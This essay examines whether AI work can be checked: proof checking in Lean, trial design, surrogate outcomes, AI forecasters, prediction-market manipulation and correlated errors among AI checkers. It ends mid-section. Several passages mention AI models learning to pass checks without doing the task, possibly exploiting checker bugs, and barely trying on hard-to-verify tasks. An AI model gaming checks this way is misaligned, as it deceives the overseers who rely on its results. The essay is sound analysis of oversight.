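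Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to this training have five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Marking a fractions test has all five properties. A program meant to make children keen readers by age twelve has few of them, because the result takes five years to appear, parents may disagree about what a keen reader is, and many other things affect the result. If Wei is right, AI will get better at raising fractions marks much sooner than at producing keen readers, which is close to what Christiano fears.

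Wei accepts that checking is sometimes no easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking faster. A school district that writes one answer key can use it to mark 100,000 papers. But AI models trained on such checks have sometimes learned to pass them without doing the task properly.

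Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, applied the idea to research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that if evaluating research is easier than doing it, people can have AI do most AI safety research and spend their own time evaluating it. His evidence includes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing such a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions.

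That figure is less impressive once corrected for chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so 77 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.39. Two committees can also agree to accept a paper that is wrong. Leike acknowledges that the experiment is about whether a paper gets into the conference, not whether it advances knowledge.

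### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

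Several replies to the post point out that a person who delegates work does not have to accept every possible program. They can demand a proof that the program stops, and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Wentworth answers that this gives little protection against an adversary, who would look for work that seems fine to the checker but isn't. The reply to that is to recruit more help in finding flaws, because a security hole may be very hard to find, but someone who has found one can demonstrate it by breaking in.

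This reply seems right about individual flaws, but another commenter objects that fixing them one by one never establishes that none are left. To know that a tutor is harmless, an optimist needs more than a list of the harms critics have found.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends the argument to ordinary goods. Wentworth expects that anyone who researched a random object in their house, such as a chair or a refrigerator, would usually find faults they hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. Buyers also can't write down a complete test of which refrigerator is best for them, because they don't fully know what they will value over the years. One reply is that a refrigerator can be well worth buying even if a month of research would have found a better one.

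Both sides can be right, because checking a result can be easier than producing it yourself and still be too slow to keep up with AI. A teacher might need an hour to write a lesson plan but only ten minutes to check one. If AI writes a hundred plans in a minute, the teacher needs nearly 17 hours to check them all.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics shows how well checking can work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Someone reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it all. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

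Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or whether its author is honest, so most tricks that work on a human reviewer fail.

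The kernel itself can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had seen no AI do this unless someone asked it to. The usual defense is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false statement, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

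Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks, which confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, ruling out a hidden extra assumption. A separately written kernel also accepted all 1.5 million definitions and results the proof depends on. Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which also passed.

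A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write it in Lean leaves out "positive". The resulting statement looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that made the statement true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

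People could quickly check that the theorem proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Number theorists had vetted the version in Lean's main library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

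Other statements are much harder to check. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the main library. Of 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed that it stated the theorem.

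AI has also made it much faster to prepare mathematics for checking. People needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Because the Riemann proof had been checked, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they had a full explanation they could read. Two days after the proof appeared, Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still rested on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove.

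### Results that depend on the world

A school district has no formal statement of "the tutors made these children's lives better". A computer could confirm that "the average score rose by 4 points", but the score is only a proxy for better lives. Experts had to agree only once on a short, fixed statement of the Riemann hypothesis, whereas parents and teachers would have to agree on what a good education is and then keep revising their answer as the tutors found ways to satisfy its wording.

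The result also depends on many people. In the discussion of his 2024 post, Wentworth imagines a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who built one connector cannot tell whether the connector caused the failure. A child's reading at twelve similarly depends on parents, friends, several teachers and perhaps a dozen versions of the tutor. By the time the district knows the result, it has probably retired the version that taught the child at seven.

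The main difficulty is that the tutors' effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, and nobody can observe the second. Suppose the district introduces the tutors and the average score rises from 64 to 68. The 4-point rise is easy to measure, but some or all of it may have come from an easier test, or from better-off families who moved in when a factory opened. To estimate the tutors' contribution, the district could choose some pupils at random to go without them for a year. If those pupils' average rises by 3 points while the tutored pupils' average rises by 4, the tutors have added about 1 point.

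### How many pupils a trial needs

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gain of 1 point is 0.05 standard deviations. It would move a pupil in the middle of the class past 2 percent of the others. In a trial that assigns individual pupils to two equal groups, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²*

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With *d* at 0.05, the district needs about 6,300 pupils in each group, or about 12,500 altogether. An effect ten times as large would need only 63 in each group. A trial with 1,000 pupils in each group sounds substantial, but it would miss the smaller effect four times out of five.

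Missing an effect this small could matter, because a harm of that size is just as hard to detect as a benefit. If each yearly update of the tutors reduced learning by 0.05 standard deviations, ten updates would reduce it by half a standard deviation. Trials that compared each update only with the previous one could miss most of these reductions.

The trial would have to be larger if the district had to assign whole schools rather than individual pupils. This might be necessary because pupils share what their tutors tell them and teachers adjust lessons for everyone in the room. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, the trial needs about 1,250 schools, however many pupils it tests in each. If past results explained 80 percent of the differences between schools, it would still need about 250, so a district with 40 schools could not run it alone.

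### Whether AI can run more experiments

AI makes some of this easier. Software can assign pupils to different tutors at random at almost no cost. If AI could also use past records to predict 75 percent of the variation in pupils' scores, the number of pupils needed would fall from 12,500 to about 3,100. Better marking helps less. If errors in the test caused a fifth of the variation, removing them all would reduce the number of pupils by only a fifth, because most of the variation comes from real differences between children.

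AI also produces more things to test. A district with 100,000 pupils can fill about 15 groups of 6,300, enough to compare 14 new versions of the tutor with the old one. Testing a thousand versions would take more than 6 million pupils. A company with 10 million pupils could run that trial using scores available within weeks, and probably should. But a trial shows only that the tutor caused a change in the measure, so a large, careful trial based on test scores may reliably select tutors that teach exam technique.

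Running more trials at once does not shorten the wait for late results, in medicine as in schools. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the argument that AI may speed up drug discovery without speeding up cures much, because clinical trials take years. They accept that trials are a bottleneck but want researchers to ask how to shorten them, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Some of the delay comes from regulation and organization, which people can change. Simulated pupils, though, are so far a poor substitute for real ones.

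Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly observes that models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. Designing a good study of whether children are becoming more curious is such a task, so AI may help least with the outcomes that most need new measures.

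The gap may narrow. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work on supervising them, but much more progress in areas where researchers had found a way to measure it. For instance, they have one AI agent try to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third model judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but useful. Like other AI judges, however, the third model needs fresh checks as developers train against it.

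### Checking a plan by looking for its flaws

AI can also criticize a plan before anyone carries it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large program written by AI. A person would struggle to find all its bugs, but could much more easily judge whether a possible bug flagged by a second model is real. Leike's 2022 essay cites an experiment in which AI critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found without them.

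*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this principle. The test is meant for a time when people can no longer write or mark questions hard enough for the best AI. One model writes a mathematics question and answers it. The other models try to find a mistake in the answer or show that the question makes no sense, and the question is usable only if they all fail. Another model then answers the question, and the model that wrote it either accepts the answer or points to a specific error. A panel of uninvolved models rules on the objection. If the panel is split, people decide.

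The people judge only narrow claims, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step, so they never have to understand the whole answer. An answer also loses if it is too obscure to check within the allotted effort, much as people replying to Wentworth recommended. Across eight models, the resulting scores were stable and correlated well with those from conventional tests. The rankings also held up when weaker models replaced the people, which suggests that a judge can be much less capable than the systems it judges, at least in mathematics.

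The method depends on witnesses, Marro and colleagues' term for evidence that proves an error and that a judge can check without reading everything else. Many flaws in the district's plans have such witnesses. A critic could point out that a proposed trial has 1,000 pupils in each group when it needs 6,300, or that it compares children whose parents volunteered with children whose parents did not. An official could confirm either flaw in minutes and save the district a wasted year. This supports the optimists, because such checks catch some failures before the delay begins.

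But if a critic objects that the tutors will make children dislike mathematics by sixteen, nothing in the plan can show whether the critic is right. Marro and colleagues accept that their method suits some fields better than others, and that an answer that survives criticism has only withstood these critics within this budget. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that Goodhart's law also applies to a reviewer's approval. If the district had AI write 10,000 plans and kept the one that drew the fewest objections, it might get an excellent plan, or one with the kinds of faults its critics don't notice. To find out which, it would have to teach some children with the plan and others without it, then wait for the results.

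## Forecasts and prediction markets in place of delayed outcomes

A school district might not have to wait until its pupils grow up to measure how they fare if it can find a surrogate outcome, an early observation that predicts a later result and can stand in for it. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, and the district could use how well pupils read at nine as a surrogate for their earnings at twenty-five. AI could make surrogates more useful by combining hundreds of early signs into one prediction. Where past data are missing, it can make a forecast from whatever it can read, or trade on a prediction market, where the price serves as a forecast.

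### The surrogate index

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates. Their method needs two sets of data. Older records contain both the early signs *S* and the late result *Y*, though the people in them need not have received the program. The experiment has treated and untreated groups and the same early signs, but no late results yet. Researchers first use the older records to learn

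*h(S) = average late result among past people with early signs S*

and then apply it to the people in the experiment:

*estimated effect = average h(S) of the treated − average h(S) of the untreated*

Suppose that past pupils earned $200 a year more at twenty-five for every extra point on a reading test at nine, and $30 more for every extra day of attendance. If pupils with an AI tutor score 5 points higher and attend 4 more days, the district could predict that the tutor will raise their earnings at twenty-five by $1,120 a year, without waiting sixteen years to measure them.

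The method relies on a fair comparison between the groups and on two main assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the program affects the late result only through the early signs in the index. This fails if the tutor improves reading but also teaches children to give up when no hint appears, and nobody records this habit. Comparability means that early signs predict the late result in the experiment just as they did in the older records. This fails if employers in 2044 no longer pay for the skills they paid for in 2010.

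Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment that had tracked participants' employment for nine years. Using only the first year and a half of employment data, they could have estimated the program's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error was 35 percent smaller than with the actual nine-year results, which would have needed about 2.4 times as many participants to match that precision. The index is more precise because it excludes variation caused by later chance events in people's lives. This was a favorable case because early employment is the same kind of outcome as later employment, and the nine-year average includes the first year and a half.

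### The heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats it suppressed to continue drug treatment or take a placebo.

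Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5 to 8.3 percent.

A surrogate index based on irregular heartbeats would have predicted that the drugs would reduce deaths. The old records correctly showed that irregular beats went with a higher risk, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways the beat count did not capture, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Millions more records of untreated patients would have made the wrong prediction look more certain.

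The doctors had only a few drugs to choose from. A system that searches thousands of tutors for the one whose pupils have the highest predicted earnings is more likely to find one that breaks the surrogacy assumption, for example by raising attendance with games that teach nothing. The district can catch some of these failures by checking the index against intermediate results. If the index at age nine predicts good reading at age twelve, but the children read badly at that age, its prediction for age twenty-five deserves little trust.

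### How accurate AI forecasters are

There are no records yet of children who spent ten years with AI tutors, so no index can draw on them. Someone has to judge the likely outcome instead, and AI systems now do this by searching the news, reasoning about what they find and giving a probability.

Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

*(forecast probability − outcome)²*

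where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a school a 55 percent chance of meeting its reading target and another gives it 95 percent. If the school succeeds, they score 0.20 and 0.0025. If it fails, they score 0.30 and 0.90, so misplaced confidence is expensive.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25. Lower scores are better, but scoring below 0.25 may take no skill. If only a tenth of the events in a set happen, a person who answers 10 percent every time without reading the questions scores 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a forecast that ignores the content of each question.

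ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts its scores for question difficulty, and lower scores are better. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the best model in October 2025 scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. That is roughly the difference between always giving the true outcome a 68 percent chance and always giving it 72 percent. The typical member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

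Newer evidence comes from a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. It compared the combined forecasts of its best bots with those of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95 percent interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave a 70 percent chance to something that then happened, the bots would score about −20 for giving it 57 percent and about −1.25 for giving it 69 percent.

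Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But developers have released stronger models since then, so the best AI forecasters have probably caught up on questions of this kind. Their accuracy relative to market prices is less clear. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.100 on 64 live market questions, too few to tell whether it was better or worse than the market.

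### From months to decades

Every question in the Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months. There is almost no live evidence about AI forecasts over many years, because language models forecast poorly until 2024.

Skill at forecasting over months may not carry over to forecasting over decades. Metaculus reminds its own bots, in their instructions, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a question about next quarter, but it can mislead over longer periods. Something with a 1 percent chance of changing each month has a 3 percent chance of changing within three months and a 97 percent chance within thirty years.

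Short tests also miss errors that grow with time. Suppose the true chance of a change is 1 percent a month, and a forecaster believes it is 0.5 percent. Over three months, the forecaster says 1.5 percent when the truth is 3. This worsens the Brier score by only 0.0002 on average, which no tournament could detect. Over twenty years, the forecaster says 70 percent when the truth is 91, which worsens the score by 0.044 on average, more than twice the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025.

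A good forecasting record over months shows that a system weighs evidence carefully and assigns appropriate confidence, and a forecaster without those skills would presumably do badly over decades too. But the record can't show whether the system correctly models slow changes, such as how a childhood spent with AI tutors affects someone's choice of career.

### Testing forecasters without waiting

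Developers often avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model about events that have already happened and telling it to use only what people knew beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into these tests. If a test in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, a model can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not yet have been graded. Search engines can also leak later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the virology institute that became famous during the pandemic.

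Even a faint leak can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from an honest answer towards the truth. The error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its former size and the Brier score to (1 − *w*)², so the share of the score that disappears is

*1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)*

Suppose a forecaster with no leaked information would give a 40 percent chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the score falls to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement the forecaster would get from knowing the outcome for certain.

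The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions that resolved after that date, so none of the models could have memorized an answer. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern that auditors read as cheating, probably because their training data were more informative about the months closest to the end of training. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage, but that a comparison with a similar model whose training ended earlier can. When they applied better tests to five models that had looked suspicious, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested. The results of such backtests can therefore be sound, but the usual check doesn't establish that they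 are.

Researchers can also test a forecaster on questions nobody can yet answer, by looking for contradictions. If an AI gives a child a 60 percent chance of finishing university and a 50 percent chance of finishing school, it has made a mistake, whatever happens to the child. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure contradictions by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. They also published 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, which anyone can use now.

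A forecaster built to adjust its answers to remove contradictions improved on the consistency checks it was built to pass, but it did not improve on others and became no more accurate. Consistency had been a good proxy for accuracy before it was optimized. Even perfectly consistent forecasts can also be wrong.

Rewarding the top score causes a different problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a forecasting contest about US politics before an election that either side is equally likely to win. A forecaster who assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly has a 50 percent chance of an excellent score, while one who reports honest probabilities is sure of a middling score. With enough entrants, someone who gambled this way will probably win. A district that hired the winner would then get an overconfident forecaster.

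### Conditional markets and futarchy

A prediction market pays people for correct forecasts, so it doesn't need anyone to grade the forecasts separately. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 70 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 70 percent likely.

To compare policies, organizers can run conditional markets, in which bets count only if a given decision is made and traders otherwise get their money back. The district could run one market on how well students will read at age twelve if it adopts a new tutor and another on how well they will read if it does not, then choose the option with the higher price. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets in a form of government called futarchy, in which elected officials would define a measure of national well-being and governments would adopt the policies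 that traders expected to raise it.

The higher price may not belong to the better policy. Suppose the new tutor would raise the average reading score by 2 points. A local factory has an even chance of closing. If it stays open, the average without the tutor will be 70, and if it closes, 60. The district is 90 percent likely to adopt the tutor if the factory closes, because the pupils will need help, and 10 percent likely if it stays open. Adoption then usually means that the factory has closed, so the correct price with the tutor is

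*0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 72 = 63*

and the correct price without it is

*0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 70 = 69*

Even traders who know exactly how good the tutor is will make it appear to do 6 points of harm. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares this to the link between vitamin D and death rates. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but largely because they are richer, thinner and healthier to begin with.

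Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points out that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem. If the district decided a few cases by coin flip and bets counted only in those cases, adoption would give traders no information about the factory. The prices would be 67 and 65, giving the true difference of 2 points. This works for the same reason as a randomized trial and has a similar drawback, because the district must sometimes choose the option that traders expect to be worse. Traders also have less reason to do research if most of their bets will be canceled.

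Always choosing the option with the highest price also gives traders a reason to lie. Suppose a trader knows that tutor A would produce an average score of 66 and tutor B one of 60, while the current forecasts are 65 and 30. The market pays traders for reducing a forecast's squared error, but only for the tutor the district adopts. If the trader is honest, the district adopts A and the trader earns 1 for correcting a one-point error. If the trader instead raises B's forecast to 67, the district adopts B, and the squared error falls from 900 to 49. The trader earns 851 for the lie, and the children get the worse tutor. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that adding chance to the decision can restore the incentive to be honest. The best option can still be by far the most likely to be chosen.

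### Markets on questions that never resolve

Some questions are never answered, such as how the district's pupils would have done this year without AI tutors. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays traders even when the answer is never known.

Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The last few traders get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final trader's. With a 1 in 60 chance of ending, an average of 50 traders would be paid this way and 10 would get the flat fee.

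The final trader has seen everyone else's forecast and also has some private information, so that trader's forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. An early trader cannot predict what later traders will know, and enough later information will outweigh any attempt to mislead them. Each trader's best strategy is therefore to report honestly if everyone else does. If traders all agreed to repeat the same number, the market would pay them nothing, because nobody would have improved on the previous forecast.

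The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, start with the same beliefs, and have information that is independent given the truth. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets cannot guarantee honesty without shared starting beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical and compares such a market to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It also rejects apparent evidence from a market where traders bet on which scientific findings would replicate. That market paid out based on its final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the actual results.

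Even if everyone is honest, the market can only combine what traders already know. If most of them are AI models with the same false belief about how children learn, the final forecast will reflect that belief and the market will reward traders for holding it. Occasionally settling a question with a real trial would help, as long as traders could not tell in advance which question would be chosen.

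### Pushing the price

In a thin market, one trader can move the price with little money. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such a change lasts on Manifold, a site where most winnings can only go to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5, or left it alone.

At first, prices in the two manipulated groups were about 10 points further apart than they would have been. Other traders had undone 25 percent of that gap after a week, and about 41 percent after sixty days in markets that were still open. Busier markets recovered faster. Within a week, 31 percent of the gap was gone in markets with above-median total trading, compared with 19 percent in those below the median. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus recovered 47 percent, compared with 23 percent for the rest,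 though that difference could be chance. Traders in the Metaculus-linked markets had another estimate to go by, while some traders in the other markets probably took the false price as evidence.

Earlier research had mostly found that manipulated prices recover quickly. Both findings may be correct, since the average market in the Manifold experiment had only 27 traders and a price moved by 5 points was still believable. Manipulation is also hard to recognize. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on the market site Polymarket. Trump won, so the trader may have been well informed rather than trying to manipulate the price.

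AI could speed up the correction, as Buterin hopes, even when the profit is small. Under Manifold's pricing formula, about $10.55 moves the price from 50 to 55 percent in a market with a pool of 100 shares on each side, each paying $1 if correct. If the true chance is 50 percent, the manipulator loses 50 cents on average, and a trader who moves the price back gains the same amount on average. That could be enough for an AI agent whose research cost a few cents, but the agent would have to do that research rather than rely on the market price.

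### Changing the result that the market pays on

Traders can also cheat by changing the outcome. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract, launched in February 2026, that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes. After the launch, net trading in Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange, jumped by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds of each period. The price then partly reversed, which suggests that traders were pushing it rather than acting on news.

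In the periods with the most extreme late trading, sides that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance of winning lost 34 percent of the time when that trading pushed against them, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. The researchers identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million from such periods in about two months, mostly at the expense of small traders. They identified the accounts by their profits, so a few may have been lucky rather than manipulative.

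Other traders did not correct this problem, which lasted about six months until a simple change in the measure solved it. The researchers published their findings at the end of June, the press reported them in July, and in August Polymarket began using an average price. The average was soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as much. A group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, since the researchers had picked them for their past success, but the bursts of late trading largely disappeared too.

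Physical measurements are vulnerable too. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the evening of April 15, 2026, a weather sensor at the main Paris airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Polymarket used the sensor's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and one trader made more than $21,000. The trader later deleted the account, according to WMOT (2026), a US radio station. The French weather service filed a police complaint about suspected tampering.

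A meteorologist who used the sensor for insurance contracts quickly noticed the jump, and so did members of a weather forum. Within four days, the bets had moved to a sensor at another airport. Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on the first sensor, so the bets had given someone a reason to corrupt a measurement that people outside the market needed. A market on a school's test scores could give strangers a reason to interfere with the test.

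### When decisions depend on the forecast

A forecast can come true because people believe it. Suppose an AI gives a boy a 30 percent chance of passing algebra, so his school puts him in a class that covers half the syllabus, and he fails. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, which is good because lower scores are better, though he might have passed in the ordinary class. If the school gives him extra help and he passes, the same forecast scores 0.49. Training a forecaster on its accuracy would favor predictions that make schools give up on children over warnings that prompt extra help. A school district could detect this by hiding the forecasts from the teachers of some randomly chosen pupils and comparing those pupils' results with everyone else's.

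The pressure is greater if someone profits from raising the forecast. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines organizations that adopt a proposal when traders expect it to raise the value of the organization's digital tokens. It describes how proposers can raise the token price conditional on adoption without creating matching value, for instance by promising to buy tokens if the proposal passes. The remedies it considers need human reviewers, which removes some of the speed and low cost that made the market attractive.

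If a school district paid a tutoring company according to its seven-year-old pupils' predicted earnings at twenty-five, the company could raise the prediction by teaching better. It could also train pupils to show the early signs the forecaster looks for, publish flattering studies for AI forecasters to read, or buy contracts in a prediction market with few traders. The district could withhold part of the payment until the pupils turn twenty-five, to give the company a stake in their actual earnings as well. But few companies would wait eighteen years for their money, and an AI system that the district retrains every month on the forecast would have no such stake.

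## Whether AI systems can check one another independently

Teachers have little time, so a school district will want other AI systems to do most of the checking of its AI tutors and forecasters. The optimists' fourth premise is that these checkers make mistakes in different places from the systems they check.

### What independence means

Two systems are independent if, given the truth about a case, an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other:

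*P(both wrong | truth) = P(first wrong | truth) × P(second wrong | truth)*

Suppose an AI tutor and an AI examiner each wrongly pass 10 percent of the pupils who don't understand fractions. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of those pupils will pass both. If they always wrongly pass the same pupils, 10 percent will pass both, and the examiner will catch none of the tutor's mistakes.

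The condition "given the truth" matters because two good examiners will agree about most pupils just by being right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share a fault.

Different owners, different training data and a lack of collusion each remove one cause of shared errors, but none guarantees independence, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 90 percent of pupils give answers that no examiner would misread, while the other 10 percent explain a wrong method so fluently that any examiner has an even chance of being fooled. Each examiner will then misjudge about 5 percent of all pupils. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both misjudge about 0.25 percent of pupils. The true figure is 2.5 percent, ten times as many, even if the two examiners have nothing in common.

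### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. To make software safer, some had several teams write the same program separately, then ran all the versions and used the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

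Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is too big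 when the points form a long, thin triangle. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

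Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish whether programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion runs. Engineers would need about three trillion runs without a joint failure to confirm that rate, by the same arithmetic as for rare harms in tutoring.

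### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers now often have a panel of AI judges rate an answer and then average or count their votes. The Kish formula, which comes from survey statistics, estimates how many independent judges such a panel is worth:

*n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

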